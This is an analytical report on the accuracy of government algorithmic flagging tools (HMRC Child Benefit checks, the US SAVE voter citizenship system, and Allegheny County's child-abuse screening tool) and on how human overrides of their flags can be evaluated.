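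It is harder to tell whether the flags themselves got worse after the pilot. The share of claimants found ineligible fell from 54% to 38%. HMRC attributes the fall to its decision to accept confirmation by phone, and the auditors agree that this probably lowered the standard of evidence. But for that and the simpler payroll check to explain the entire fall, roughly a quarter of the people HMRC cleared would have to have been ineligible, which seems high. The five-year search probably also produced worse matches, but the totals don't show how much each change contributed.

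The pilot's reported result has also changed. Tomlinson told Parliament in November 2025 that 933 of the 3,656 people in the pilot had been eligible, and that HMRC therefore expected most of the new suspensions to be correct. The auditors later put the number of eligible people at 1,411. Some people may have won a reconsideration in between, but neither source explains the difference.

The flags were by far the least accurate in Northern Ireland. Marks (2026), HMRC's chief executive, told the Treasury Committee in September that 744 of the 826 people investigated there, or 90%, were eligible. Dunton (2026), in *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*, reports that an HMRC director suggested the pilot had been too small to reveal this, since it probably covered only about 140 cases there. But if the flags had been as inaccurate in the pilot, about 126 of those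 140 people would have been eligible, compared with the 65 or so expected at the pilot's overall rate. A difference that large would have stood out if anyone had broken the results down by region. The shorter search may have made the problem smaller in the pilot, but sample size alone does not convincingly explain why the pilot failed to reveal it. The auditors recommend that HMRC analyse its results for different groups of claimants.

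### Why the early counts were misleading

The figures in Marks's letter show how much the apparent precision depended on when someone looked:

| Month | Eligible | Ineligible | Ineligible share of closed cases | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2,500 | 600 | 19% | 20,800 |
| November | 10,800 | 1,000 | 8% | 12,000 |
| December | 12,800 | 1,000 | 8% | 10,000 |
| January 2026 | 13,100 | 5,000 | 27% | 5,700 |
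| February | 13,700 | 9,600 | 41% | 500 |
| July | 14,400 | 9,300 | 39% | 100 |

A parent living in Britain could resolve a flag with a phone call, and the payroll check cleared thousands of people in a couple of weeks. HMRC took much longer to rule against someone because it had to give them time to reply. More than nine in ten flags would therefore have appeared wrong if judged only by the cases closed before Christmas.

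HMRC's published totals added to the confusion. The Detail's *'Deeply troubling'* reports that HMRC first told Parliament it had found 3,673 of the 23,794 people to be eligible by the end of October. That is only 15%, but most of the other cases were still undecided. The total rose to 14,994 a month later and 17,048 by the end of December. According to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), HMRC discovered that these later totals were too high because they included cases it had screened out without opening an enquiry. Its corrected figure for December is 12,800.

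The final figures have a different weakness, because HMRC ended the awards of people who never replied and evidently counted them as ineligible. Dunton reports that in January 5,600 cases were still open because the claimants had not answered letters or calls, and that HMRC deemed them to have left the country. HMRC closed about 9,500 cases between the end of December and the end of February, and found the claimants ineligible in about nine in ten of them. People who didn't reply therefore probably account for much of the 39%, although the published totals don't separate them from those HMRC ruled out on evidence.

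A claimant's failure to reply is better evidence of ineligibility here than in most benefit checks, because a family that has emigrated may never see a letter sent to its old address, while a family still in Britain would probably notice that its payments had stopped. But it isn't proof. The number of people ruled ineligible fell from 9,600 in March to 9,300 in July as claimants asked HMRC to reconsider, so at least 3% of those rulings were wrong. Other claimants may have had a good case and not pursued it.

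The latest results need the same caution. By 27 July HMRC had opened almost 4,100 enquiries under the new process and closed about 650. Almost half of the claimants in the closed cases were ineligible. The final share will be higher if, as before, people who don't reply take longest to process. HMRC has since made the programme part of its normal operations. In September Marks expected the savings to be lower than the £350 million originally forecast over five years. One of HMRC's proposals for making up the difference is to search a longer period of travel, this time with a safeguard against flagging absences that ended before the award began.

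### A model for choosing Universal Credit reviews

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is also looking at how it could use travel data. Meanwhile, it is testing a model that helps choose which claims for Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age, to put through a Targeted Case Review. According to the Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review*, these reviews may find that someone is getting too much, getting too little or committing fraud. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported the test on 19 November, along with the department's assurance that staff will make all the decisions.

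In October, a member of Parliament had asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation. Greenwood (2026), in *Social Security Benefits*, answered that the department does not use such models to refer claims "directly" for fraud investigation. This is compatible with the November disclosure, because the model only suggests claims for review, and any referral to investigators would come from an official. But the answer covers only direct referrals, so it gives Parliament no information about models whose flags reach investigators through a reviewer.

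The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) already used a model in a similar way for advance payments of Universal Credit. The department told MPs that over three years the model had identified about 7,000 high-risk requests that staff reviewed and rejected. To judge the model's precision, MPs would also need to know how many flagged requests staff approved.

Less is known about how reviewers' findings will change the new model. The Guardian's *How the DWP is using AI to check benefit claims for fraud* (2023) includes a diagram of an earlier DWP model in which the outcome of each review goes back into the algorithm. PublicTechnology's *DWP deploys algorithm for UC journals to detect risk of harm* (2025) describes a separate tool that looks for signs of harm in claimants' messages, which the department can retrain using flags added by staff. It is unclear whether reviewers in the new test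 can record why a selected claim was sound. Outcomes alone would have been little help to HMRC, which had to add ferry records to address some of its false positives and exclude a whole route to address others.

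## Voter citizenship checks in the US: errors found by county clerks

HMRC could fix its Child Benefit checks within weeks because the same organisation chose the cases, stopped the payments and answered the phones. Citizenship checks on American voters, by contrast, involve three levels of government. A federal agency runs the search tool, a state office submits the list of registered voters, and county officials, often called clerks, investigate the flagged voters and change the rolls. In late 2025, clerks in Missouri and Texas found that the tool had flagged many citizens as possible noncitizens. They couldn't change the tool, and the evidence they collected went first to a state office.

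### How SAVE looks up a voter

The tool is the Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements system (SAVE), which dates from the 1980s. US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), runs it. Government agencies mostly used it to check whether immigrants qualified for public benefits. It was little help with voter rolls because officials had to pay for each search and enter the person's DHS immigration number, which voter registration forms don't ask for.

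In March 2025 President Trump ordered DHS to give states free access to federal citizenship data. According to a joint investigation by ProPublica and The Texas Tribune, USCIS had 30 days to remake its citizenship-checking system, and one of its officials was proud that the agency had tested and deployed the new version in two weeks. USCIS added Social Security records, which cover most Americans. States could then upload their entire voter rolls and search by name, date of birth and the last four digits of a Social Security number. By September 2026 the new version had checked more than 65 million voters in 26 states and flagged 28,635 as potential noncitizens, according to government figures in NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026).

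SAVE checks the Social Security record first, and searches other databases if that record shows that the voter is not a citizen. Suppose a noncitizen gets a Social Security number when she starts work in the US in 2012, and becomes a citizen in 2019. Social Security may still list her as a noncitizen if nobody has updated her record. DHS has a record of her naturalisation, but USCIS told Missouri that SAVE could search some of its most accurate citizenship records only by immigration number, which SAVE can't always find. If the search fails, SAVE flags her despite the DHS record.

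People who became citizens as children are also hard to identify as citizens. Anthony Nel moved from South Africa to Texas when he was eight and became a citizen as a teenager when his parents naturalised. According to a USCIS fact sheet, SAVE may be unable to confirm the citizenship of someone like Nel who has no certificate from USCIS and whom Social Security doesn't list as a citizen. NPR's *Trump's SAVE tool is looking for noncitizen voters* reports that SAVE's review process normally has several steps, but the second and third aren't available for searches by Social Security number, the kind states use for voter rolls.

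### Missouri's shrinking lists

Missouri began by checking about 6,000 voters whose citizenship it had some reason to doubt, and had results by October 2025. In early November, US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) told Missouri and four other states that some of the people it had flagged were citizens, and sent amended results. Missouri used these results to draw up lists of flagged voters for its counties. It told clerks to change these voters' status so that the voters couldn't vote while the state verified the flags.

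Brianna Lennon, the clerk of Boone County, Missouri, received a list of 74 flagged voters. The second was a man whose registration form had been initialled by one of her staff, who had helped him register at his naturalisation ceremony. Other clerks recognised neighbours and colleagues on their lists. In St. Louis, the Board of Election Commissioners followed its attorney's advice and left its flagged voters eligible. On 3 December, more than 70 clerks from both parties wrote to the speaker of the state House that the lists included "individuals we know to be U.S. citizens". FactCheck.org's *Flaws in Government Tool to ID Noncitizen Voters* quotes the letter. When reporters asked Missouri's secretary of state, Denny Hoskins, whether it was a problem to bar voters before verifying the flags, he said that was a "good point".

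In January 2026 the state sent out revised lists and told clerks to restore the voters it had flagged in error. St. Louis County's list fell from 691 names to 133, and Boone County's from 74 to 33. Even if every remaining flag was right, about 81% of the first flags in St. Louis County and 55% in Boone County were wrong. The man whom Lennon's staff had registered was no longer on her list.

The clerks probably caused only a small part of this reduction. They can't have caused the November corrections, because they hadn't yet seen the lists, and USCIS attributed those corrections to improvements in how it obtained and reviewed citizenship data. New data may explain much of the January revision. When a Missouri official asked why a voter flagged in October came up as a citizen in a later search, USCIS replied that DHS had gained access to passport records between the two searches. Such records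 could clear hundreds of people at once, whereas clerks in a large county would personally recognise very few of the 558 who came off the list there. The state hasn't said what prompted the revision, so the clerks' complaints may have led it to search again sooner.

Their refusals had a clearer effect, keeping flagged voters in St. Louis eligible while the state was still finding out which flags were wrong. The passport records didn't help citizens who had never had a passport, and the state acknowledged that even the January lists might not be final.

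### Texas passes its flags to the counties

Texas uploaded its entire roll of more than 18 million voters to SAVE, which flagged 2,724 of them. On 16 October 2025 the secretary of state's office put each county's list into the electronic system that assigns it tasks, but didn't tell the counties. Travis County, which includes Austin, said in a court brief (2026) that it first heard of its list from a press release four days later. An official in Wharton County told colleagues that someone at the state office had been ordered not to mention the lists while counties were busy with early voting.

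The state asked counties to investigate and write to anyone whose citizenship they couldn't confirm. Voters had 30 days to send proof before the county cancelled their registration. But the state didn't say what an investigation should include. Some clerks waited for instructions, and others simply sent the letters. Dee Wilcher, a clerk in Anderson County, gave people many chances to reply because she didn't want to remove citizens and look "stupid".

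The Department of Public Safety (DPS) issues driving licences and is supposed to see proof of citizenship from anyone who registers to vote there, so its records were an obvious place to look. But Texas, like HMRC, had left out an upfront check of records that the government already held. Christina Adkins, the state's elections director, later gave counties two reasons, according to a recording reported by The Texas Tribune (2026). First, DPS itself uses SAVE, so her office hadn't expected its records to differ much. Second, DPS staff would have had to look up each voter by hand, and counties had only until early December to act before the March primary, because federal law restricts systematic removals in the 90 days before a federal election.

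The second reason is partly convincing. When the state finally asked DPS to check the whole list, in May 2026, the work took about six weeks. If DPS had started in mid-October, it would have finished only days before the deadline. But the deadline only limited when counties could remove voters, so the state could have told them to wait for the results before cancelling registrations.

Travis County staff noticed the problem within days and asked the state office on 27 October why people who had registered at DPS were on the list. The office couldn't explain it and sent them to DPS, which said it "does not verify citizenship for county registrars". The county's voter registrar, Celia Israel, wrote to both agencies in November, and DPS replied that it would assist if the state office asked it to. The state office sent her the DPS results on 12 December, more than six weeks after the county's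 first enquiry. Voters who received a letter had 30 days to find the same proof.

### Three figures for Travis County

Accounts differ on whether 26, 65 or 11 of the 97 people flagged in Travis County had apparently shown that they were citizens. The county's records showed that 26 had registered to vote at DPS and so should have shown proof of citizenship. Another 39 had registered elsewhere but had a driving licence number on file. The county reasoned that the state must already have screened them in its monthly comparison of the voter roll with DPS records. The Washington Times (2026) reports that, according to the county, DPS had verified the citizenship of all 65 people in the two groups.

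DPS had proof of citizenship for only 11 of the 97. According to The Texas Tribune, these were eight of the 26 people who had registered at DPS and three who had registered elsewhere. People can get a licence by showing lawful presence in the country, for which a work visa or green card is enough.

The figure of 65 was therefore inferred from how the procedures were meant to work, while the figure of 11 comes from counting documents. Some of the other 86 may also be citizens, for instance if they naturalised after getting a licence. But if USCIS had accepted the county's first report unchanged, it would have cleared more than 50 people without evidence. The search for documents also revealed a possible fault in how DPS registers voters.

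### How many of the Texas flags were wrong

ProPublica and The Texas Tribune surveyed all 177 Texas counties with flagged voters and received data from 97 that had checked DPS records or sent letters. In those counties, more than 5% of the flagged voters had proved to be citizens by February 2026. This is a minimum, because some people who never answered may be citizens too. Denton County cancelled Nel's registration after he missed his deadline while waiting for a new passport. In Cameron County, a relative of another flagged citizen told the elections administrator that the family feared meeting federal officers if the voter brought documents to a county building.

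Denton County's results show how much the missing answers matter. By NPR's count in December 2025, 14 of its 84 flagged voters had proved that they were citizens, and another 14 had marked on their registration forms that they were not. The remaining 56, including Nel, hadn't answered. Depending on how many of the others who didn't answer are citizens, the county's precision could be anywhere from 17% to 82%. (A later count by ProPublica and The Texas Tribune has 12 proven citizens, which hardly changes the range.)

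The statewide DPS check found a share of citizens about four times the survey's minimum. *Texas announces noncitizen voting charges, investigations* (Contreras, 2026) reports that by September the state had confirmed that 578 of the 2,724, or 21%, were citizens. This is also a minimum, because DPS can't confirm a citizen who never showed it proof. Adkins told counties in the summer of 2026 to reinstate the citizens the check identified.

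The state also referred 117 cases of possible noncitizen voting to the attorney general. Declare's *Texas, Arizona Officials Release New Findings about Noncitizen Voters* (2026) replaced the 2,724 in its tracker with this number. But the 117 cases include only people who may have voted, so they aren't a count of the correct flags. The head of the county election officials' association said that more than half of those flagged appeared never to have voted. About 2,000 flagged people are in neither the 578 nor the 117. Some of them are noncitizens who were registered by mistake and never voted, and SAVE flagged them correctly.

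Clerks confirmed several cases of this kind. The 14 people in Denton County had answered the citizenship question honestly, but election workers registered them anyway, so SAVE had found a mistake made by the county. Other voters told clerks that they had misunderstood a question when getting a driving licence. In Maricopa County, Arizona, the county attorney investigated 60 flagged people with voting records and found that 52 were citizens and eight were noncitizens who had voted at least once in the past 16 years. That is a precision of 13%, but precision across all 137 of the county's flags may be higher, because noncitizens who are registered by mistake are less likely to vote than citizens are.

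Utah used SAVE only after comparing its 2 million voters with driving licence records, which left 71,314 people whose citizenship was unclear. SAVE reduced that number to 8,836. State staff then reviewed those records and cut the list by about 94%, to 486, before sending any letters. The state confirmed one noncitizen, who had never voted. Only 52 people replied to the letters, so the number of noncitizens could be higher.

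### Who is responsible for a wrong flag

What a false positive does to a voter depends largely on the state. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration promotes program to check voter eligibility* describes the rules in several of them:

| State | What happens to a flagged voter |
|---|---|
| Missouri (late 2025) | The voter temporarily can't vote while the state checks |
| Texas | The voter has 30 days to prove citizenship before the county cancels the registration |
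| Kansas | The voter can cast a ballot, but officials set it aside and may not count it |
| North Carolina | The county must offer a hearing before it cancels the registration |
| Ohio | The county must promptly cancel the registration of anyone the state identifies as a noncitizen |

This variety supports the federal agency's main defence, which is that USCIS provides a tool and states decide whether someone whose citizenship SAVE can't verify should stay on the roll. Brian Broderick, who leads the USCIS division that oversees SAVE, made this argument and acknowledged that SAVE can't always find the latest information on people born abroad. But DHS also acts on the flags itself. The Washington Times reports that by March 2026 DHS had flagged more than 25,000 voters and referred more than 20,000 names to its own investigators. A citizen could therefore come under criminal investigation because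 of an outdated federal record, whatever the state decided.

Texas officials made the counties responsible for investigating flagged voters. The secretary of state's spokesperson, Alicia Pierce, said the office hadn't reviewed the flags because it isn't an investigative agency. Jane Nelson, then secretary of state, told Travis County that she had asked counties to treat SAVE's strong matches as weak ones so they would do their own research. Texas's agreement with USCIS required "additional verification" of any voter whom SAVE couldn't confirm as a citizen. Travis County argues that the state broke this condition by not consulting DPS. The state could reply that the counties' investigations were the verification, but this argument would be more convincing if the state had given counties the records they needed.

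Ohio's secretary of state, Frank LaRose, said voters' rights are not in danger because anyone can restore a cancelled registration by showing proof of citizenship. Texas has the same safeguard. It works for voters who know about the cancellation and have the documents, but Denton County wrote to Nel only once, and he thought the envelope looked like junk mail.

When a flagged Texan proves citizenship, the county must send a copy of the document to the state office, which passes it on to USCIS. In April 2026 Nelson wrote to USCIS that counties had obtained proof of citizenship from flagged voters, and asked the agency to tell her office if it could confirm that anyone it had identified as a noncitizen was a citizen. She called SAVE "a critically important data set" and noted that state licence records were also sometimes out of date. Her office had received no reply by July, according to The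 Texas Tribune. Without a reply, Texas couldn't tell its clerks whether their documents had led to any correction, or whether the next search would flag the same people again.

### The accuracy figure and the courts

In spring 2026 USCIS told Congress that SAVE's accuracy had fallen from 99% in 2024 to 98% in 2025, and it lowered its target from 99% to 97%. It said that cases had become more complex and that it had lost many experienced employees. The figure measures how often USCIS employees are right when they check a case by hand, so it can't be used to work out the error rate for voter searches. An error rate of 2% in 60 million searches would mean 1.2 million errors, far more than the total number of flags. The share of flags that are right can't be 98% either, because only about 500 of the 25,000 flags nationwide would then be wrong, and Texas alone has confirmed 578 wrong ones.

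Federal courts disagreed about whether states could use the expanded system. In June 2026 a district judge in Washington blocked it for violating privacy and administrative law. In July another judge ordered DHS to restore access for Florida, Indiana, Iowa and Ohio because of an earlier settlement. An appeals court refused to lift the June order, but on 25 September the Supreme Court suspended it by six votes to three. The majority wrote that the order prevented the government from helping states with individual checks, which remain legal in the 90 days before an election. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson objected that the majority hadn't considered the possible harm, including the risk that states would cancel the registrations of recently naturalised citizens. None of these rulings stopped Texas from investigating the flags it already had.

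The Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank, published the first systematic study of SAVE's voter checks in December 2026. It found that 22% of the people flagged were citizens and that the true share is probably higher, according to Stella, in *1 in 5 'potential noncitizens' flagged by DHS database are citizens*. The centre still considers SAVE useful for confirming that most voters are citizens, provided officials carefully check the few it flags. In the long run, it would prefer Congress to adapt a different system that Social Security has used since 2004 to verify new voters' details. This could give election offices a firmer legal basis. However, Social Security's outdated citizenship records are a main cause of SAVE's false positives, so the adapted system would need a better source for people who naturalised after getting their Social Security number.

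## What override records and interviews with staff show

When officials override a child's risk score, the record rarely shows whether they were right, because no document can settle whether a child is in danger the way a passport or naturalisation certificate can settle a doubtful SAVE flag. A software error at Allegheny County's child-abuse hotline made an unusual test possible. For about a year and a half, the software displayed some incorrect scores, and researchers later compared them with the scores staff should have seen.

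### How the hotline's scores went wrong

The county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. The tool gives each case a score from 1 to 20 to help a call worker and a supervisor decide whether to investigate. It bases the score on county records, such as earlier contact with child welfare, criminal justice and mental health services. Its first version made two predictions for every child in the case: whether a court would remove the child from home, and whether someone would report the child again. Staff saw only the highest of these scores. If any child's removal score was 18 or more, the tool also raised a flag labelled "mandatory screen-in", but a worker could still close the case without an investigation if a supervisor agreed.

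Some of the tool's database queries wrongly returned zeros. If a mother had three earlier reports against her, for example, the tool might have counted none and shown a lower score, while the worker could still read all three in the county's records.

In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the displayed scores with scores recalculated from correct data. They studied 11,802 cases in which staff saw a score and were free to decide, excluding cases that the law requires the county to investigate, such as alleged sexual abuse. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right.

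Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. If they had simply followed the display, the two rates would have been the same. Staff investigated 66% of all flagged cases and overrode the flag in the other third or so. When the flag was wrong, meaning that correct data would not have produced it, they investigated 57% of cases and overrode the flag in 43%.

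Staff also investigated cases that should have been flagged at roughly the same rate no matter how much too low the displayed score was, even when the error was more than 12 points. They still used the tool, though. Before August 2016 they investigated 58% of the cases that would have been flagged, and afterwards 71%, while the overall investigation rate stayed at around 45%.

The social workers who investigated provide a partial check on these choices. Among investigated cases with displayed scores of 11 to 15, they opened a case for services in more than half of those with underestimated scores and in 15% of the others. According to *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026), they couldn't see the scores, so they weren't just agreeing with the tool. But nobody knows what they would have found in the cases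 that staff closed.

### Better evidence on low scores than on wrong flags

The comparison is less clean because the fault did not occur at random. In a re-analysis with the same main title as the earlier paper, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) found that the features of a case partly predicted the errors. They therefore adjusted for the month, the worker and the type of allegation.

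Staff were more likely to investigate a case with an underestimated score than a correctly scored case with the same true score. If they had only been correcting for the error, they should have investigated both groups at about the same rate. Investigations of the underestimated cases also led more often to services or to the reopening of an old case. These families were probably at higher risk than even their correct scores indicated, and staff may have recognized this from the call without noticing that the displayed score was wrong. Whether or not they noticed the error, staff avoided dismissing many cases with misleadingly low scores.

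The evidence on wrong flags is much weaker, because Fogliato and colleagues found only 41 of them. If the earlier analysis had about as many wrong flags, the 95% interval around its 57% figure runs from roughly 42% to 72%. The difference from the 66% for all flags could easily be due to chance.

The re-analysis also compares wrongly flagged cases with correctly scored cases that had the same true score and no flag. The odds of an investigation were about 2.4 times as high for the wrongly flagged cases, and those investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. Neither result met the researchers' standard for statistical significance, but they treat the pattern as a hint of automation bias. Both comparisons could be right, since staff may have rejected wrong flags more often than right ones and still have rejected too few, so the hotline offers little reassurance to an agency worried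 mainly about false positives.

The overrides did not fix the tool either. Staff could see the correct records, but the tool displayed a score without the figures used to calculate it. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that staff might have spotted the fault if they had seen those figures, although they might also have trusted the figures and stopped reading the records. The county could have rerun the tool on a sample of the overridden cases. Some of the new scores would have differed from the ones displayed, which would have been enough reason to look for a fault.

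Successful overrides may even help a faulty tool survive. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) describes them as an improvised repair that keeps a flawed system running. The researchers examined 40 systems that critics wanted to shut down and found that the owners had abandoned 24 (60%). They chose well-documented controversies, so that figure doesn't estimate the abandonment rate for public tools in general. But the point about repair applies to the hotline, because a manager who saw only the final decisions would have had less reason to suspect the scores.

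It is also uncertain whether other staff would do as well. The hotline's workers could hear the caller's account and search the records themselves, and many had learned the job before the tool arrived. By July 2021, five of 13 call workers and supervisors whom researchers interviewed there said they had never done their current job without the tool.

### Whether overrides narrowed racial disparities

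The best-known evidence that overrides can make a tool's effects fairer comes from the same hotline. A research team compared what staff decided between August 2016 and May 2018 with what would have happened if the county had investigated every case with a "high risk" score of 15 or more and closed the others. In its first analysis, the tool alone would have investigated 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. The gap in staff decisions was 9 points. The narrower gap seemed to come with lower accuracy, as staff decisions were correct for 46.5% of children, compared with 51.0% for the tool alone.

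The county then told the team that some of the identifiers in its data were unreliable and that it should have excluded different cases. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities*, repeated the work with new data:

| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points | Decisions counted as accurate |
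|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 | 48.4% |
| Staff using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 | 50.4% |

With the changed data, the difference in disparity stayed almost the same, but the loss of accuracy disappeared and the accuracy result changed sign. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think their data can show whether staff or the tool was more accurate. The hotline therefore can't be cited as proof of whether fairness reduces accuracy.

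The number of investigations can't explain most of the hypothetical tool's larger racial gap. The tool would have selected about 59% of these children for investigation, compared with 47% for staff, and this may account for some of the difference. Fogliato and colleagues therefore kept the total number of investigations the same and had the tool select the highest-scoring cases. It would then have selected 66% of cases involving a Black child and 51% of the others, a gap of 15 points, compared with 9 for staff.

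Fogliato and colleagues conclude that staff narrowed the racial disparity by relying on other information about the family. They found no clear sign that staff followed the scores more closely for one race than for the other. Interviews offer a plausible explanation. Staff thought the tool scored families too high if they had long histories with public services, which poor families and Black families are more likely to have. Some also discounted calls that they thought reflected a caller's prejudice. One supervisor said the smaller disparity was "not the intention, just the outcome".

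Rittenhouse and colleagues call the comparison with the tool alone "purely theoretical", because the county never meant the tool to work without people. They compared decisions before and after the county introduced the tool, using 79,725 cases from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool, staff were 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a case involving a Black child than one involving a white child. Introducing the tool reduced that gap by about 3 points. The gap in removals from home within three months also fell, by about 1.7 points, or nearly half.

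Two of the three authors helped develop the tool, but their study design is reasonable. It assumes that nothing else changed the gap in investigations at the same time. For removals, they could check this assumption against cases that the law requires the county to investigate, which the tool couldn't affect, and got similar results.

Fogliato and colleagues found no such improvement. In their data, the gap was 9 points both before and after the tool was introduced. Their records stop in December 2017, so their data on the tool come only from the period when some scores were wrong. Rittenhouse and colleagues followed it until September 2019, by which time the county had replaced the model twice. Better scores or the larger sample could explain the different results.

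*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) calls it ironic that staff have to correct biases the tool introduced. It is right that the tool's scores, used alone, would have widened the gap between the two groups. But if the before-and-after study is right, staff with the tool treated the groups more alike than staff without it. The reduction in disparity was concentrated among the highest-scoring cases, where the tool made an investigation the default and staff needed a supervisor's approval to override it. So the hotline's record doesn't support the conclusion that more overrides always mean less disparity.

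### How to judge an override when the outcome is uncertain

The accuracy figures near 50% depend on what the researchers counted as a correct decision. They counted an investigation as correct if the county removed the child from home within two years or someone reported the child again within two months, and closing the case as correct if neither happened.

Whether a child is later removed or reported again depends partly on the decision itself. A court rarely removes a child whom nobody has investigated, so an investigation makes removal more likely. Closing a case leaves any problem in place, which may make another report more likely. When staff overrode the tool, the researchers had to score its advice by what happened after the opposite decision.

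A second report may also be weak evidence of danger. Staff described separated parents who repeatedly reported each other, and the developers stopped predicting new reports in the 2018 version. One worker pointed out that removal doesn't always involve abuse either, because families sometimes lose custody over conflict with a teenager. Staff said they were looking for immediate threats, such as an intoxicated parent or an empty fridge, and hardly thought about what a court might do in two years. Stapleton and colleagues compare judging staff by the tool's targets to scoring players at "a game they are not actually playing".

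That is a fair objection to ranking staff below the tool, but it can't show that their overrides were right. Testing staff judgement requires some outcome to compare it with. Rittenhouse and colleagues use removals, and report that both kinds of error fell for Black and white children after the tool was introduced. Staff's complaint applies to this measure too, but removal normally requires a court order, so it doesn't reflect only the hotline's opinion. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment at another agency, used children's hospital stays for injuries, which are further from the agency's control.

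Even a perfect outcome measure couldn't show whether a single override was right, because a risk score is a probability. For example, a well-calibrated tool might give each of 100 families a 40% risk of serious harm, and staff might override it for 30 of them. If staff chose those 30 at random, serious harm would occur in about 12 of them, and most would avoid it. If it occurs in only 3, then it occurs in 37 of the other 70, or 53%, and staff have evidently separated the safer families from the rest. The overrides would be worthwhile as a group, even though three of them ended badly.

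This test compares groups of cases, so it needs many overrides and an outcome that the decision hasn't altered much. It suits document checks better than child protection, because a legal expert can reread a draft decision and say whether it cites the right regulation, regardless of what the adjudicator did about the flag.

### What an override rate can and can't show

The hotline's staff overrode about a third of the tool's flags in the first 17 months. The team behind the racial comparison first calculated a rate of 21%, counting children and using corrected scores up to May 2018. The override rate therefore depends on the unit counted and the version of the score used, so two agencies should agree on both before comparing their rates. In *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), the county's human services department says only that supervisors "regularly"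 override the tool's default decisions.

Staff reportedly override some other tools much less often, including Poland's former system for profiling unemployed people, a tool that the UK Home Office uses in immigration cases, and VioGén, which helps Spanish police assess the danger to women who report violence by a partner. A low override rate alone doesn't show that officials are rubber-stamping the tool's results, as critics tend to conclude, or that the tool works, as an agency may claim.

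Let p be the tool's precision, c the share of wrong flags that reviewers override, and m the share of right flags that they override by mistake. The override rate is then (1 − p)c + pm. One number can't reveal three unknowns. Here are two imaginary agencies, each with 1,000 flags and an override rate of 5%:

| | Good tool, careful reviewers | Poor tool, careless reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Right flags | 950 | 600 |
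| Wrong flags | 50 | 400 |
| Wrong flags overridden | 40 | 44 |
| Right flags overridden | 10 | 6 |
| Wrong flags followed | 10 | 356 |

The quickest way to tell these agencies apart is to have other experts examine a random sample of cases with accepted flags, without seeing the flag or the first decision. In 200 such cases, they would find about two wrong flags at the first agency and about 75 at the second. If they also examine some cases with overridden flags, the agency can estimate all three unknowns.

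Other data are easier to collect but less conclusive. An agency that assigns cases to reviewers at random can compare their override rates. If one reviewer overrides 1% of flags and another 20%, the tool's quality can't explain the difference, though the agency would still have to find out which reviewer was right. Logs can show that a reviewer accepted a flag without opening the underlying record, but not whether a reviewer who opened it read it carefully. The agency could also plant a few test cases with known errors, as long as it removes them before they affect a real person. The hotline's fault was an accidental test of this kind, and it was informative because researchers knew the correct scores.

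A high override rate is also ambiguous, because reviewers may be catching a bad tool's mistakes, or they may distrust a good tool because they once saw it fail, a tendency psychologists call algorithm aversion. The hotline's staff can't have been rejecting scores out of general distrust, because their decisions followed the correct scores more closely than the displayed ones.

Agencies can also lower the override rate without improving the tool, by making it more work to reject a recommendation than to accept it. The Home Office tool reportedly asks officials for a reason only when they reject its recommendation. Telangana had a similar rule. At the hotline, an override of the highest-risk flag requires written reasons and a supervisor's approval. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, staff need no such approval to investigate a case that the tool marks as low risk.

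There is a case for asking staff to explain why they reject a flag. Closing a high-risk case without an investigation may leave a child in danger, and a written reason lets others check the decision and helps the tool's owners learn why staff reject flags. However, if staff explain only rejections, nobody records when reviewers accept a flag because they are short of time. An agency could ask for a one-line reason on a random tenth of all decisions, including acceptances. If a flag can make someone lose a benefit or a vote, there is a good argument for asking for a reason every time staff accept it, because accepting the flag is what causes the harm.

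### What staff know that the tool doesn't

Records show how often staff overrode a score but rarely why. In July 2021 the researchers who had compared the racial gaps visited the hotline's office, watched staff at work, and interviewed nine call workers and four supervisors. Their interviews are the most detailed account of how officials decide whether to trust such a tool. All 13 interviewees were volunteers from one office, and some of what they said about management was impression rather than established fact.

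Most overrides began with something that wasn't in the data. In one case, the tool gave the maximum score of 20 to a family with many earlier reports. The worker wanted to close the case because the child was already in custody and an investigation would achieve nothing. In another, staff thought a father's record had raised the score, but he was in jail and had no contact with the child. The tool also scored some cases too low. It marked one as low risk although the caller said that a mother was withholding her daughter's psychiatric medicine. An earlier report had made a similar allegation, and the worker overrode the tool and recommended an investigation.

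These cases need different remedies. The tool's owners could add a check for children in custody. They could remove a father from the calculation if they had reliable data about who sees the child, but they may not have it. No practical list of categories could capture everything a caller says, so some overrides will always be necessary and shouldn't count as evidence of a fault. Reason codes would help if they separated overrides made because the data were wrong from those made because staff had information that the tool couldn't take into account.

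Staff were less reliable at explaining why the tool produced a particular score. They had received little training, and the county told them little about the model because it feared they would adjust their entries to get the score they wanted. They tried to work it out themselves by guessing scores in advance as a game, and sometimes by running the tool with and without a family member to see what changed. They correctly inferred that earlier reports raised the score. But many believed that larger families always scored higher, when having more children slightly lowered the score. Some also thought the tool still used welfare records, which it had dropped in 2018.

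These workers could therefore report correctly that a score was too high but be wrong about the cause. The tool's owners shouldn't dismiss a report for that reason. One supervisor had seen a score fall from 14 to 7 when nothing in the case seemed to have changed. The supervisor couldn't explain the drop, but the developers could have looked up both runs.

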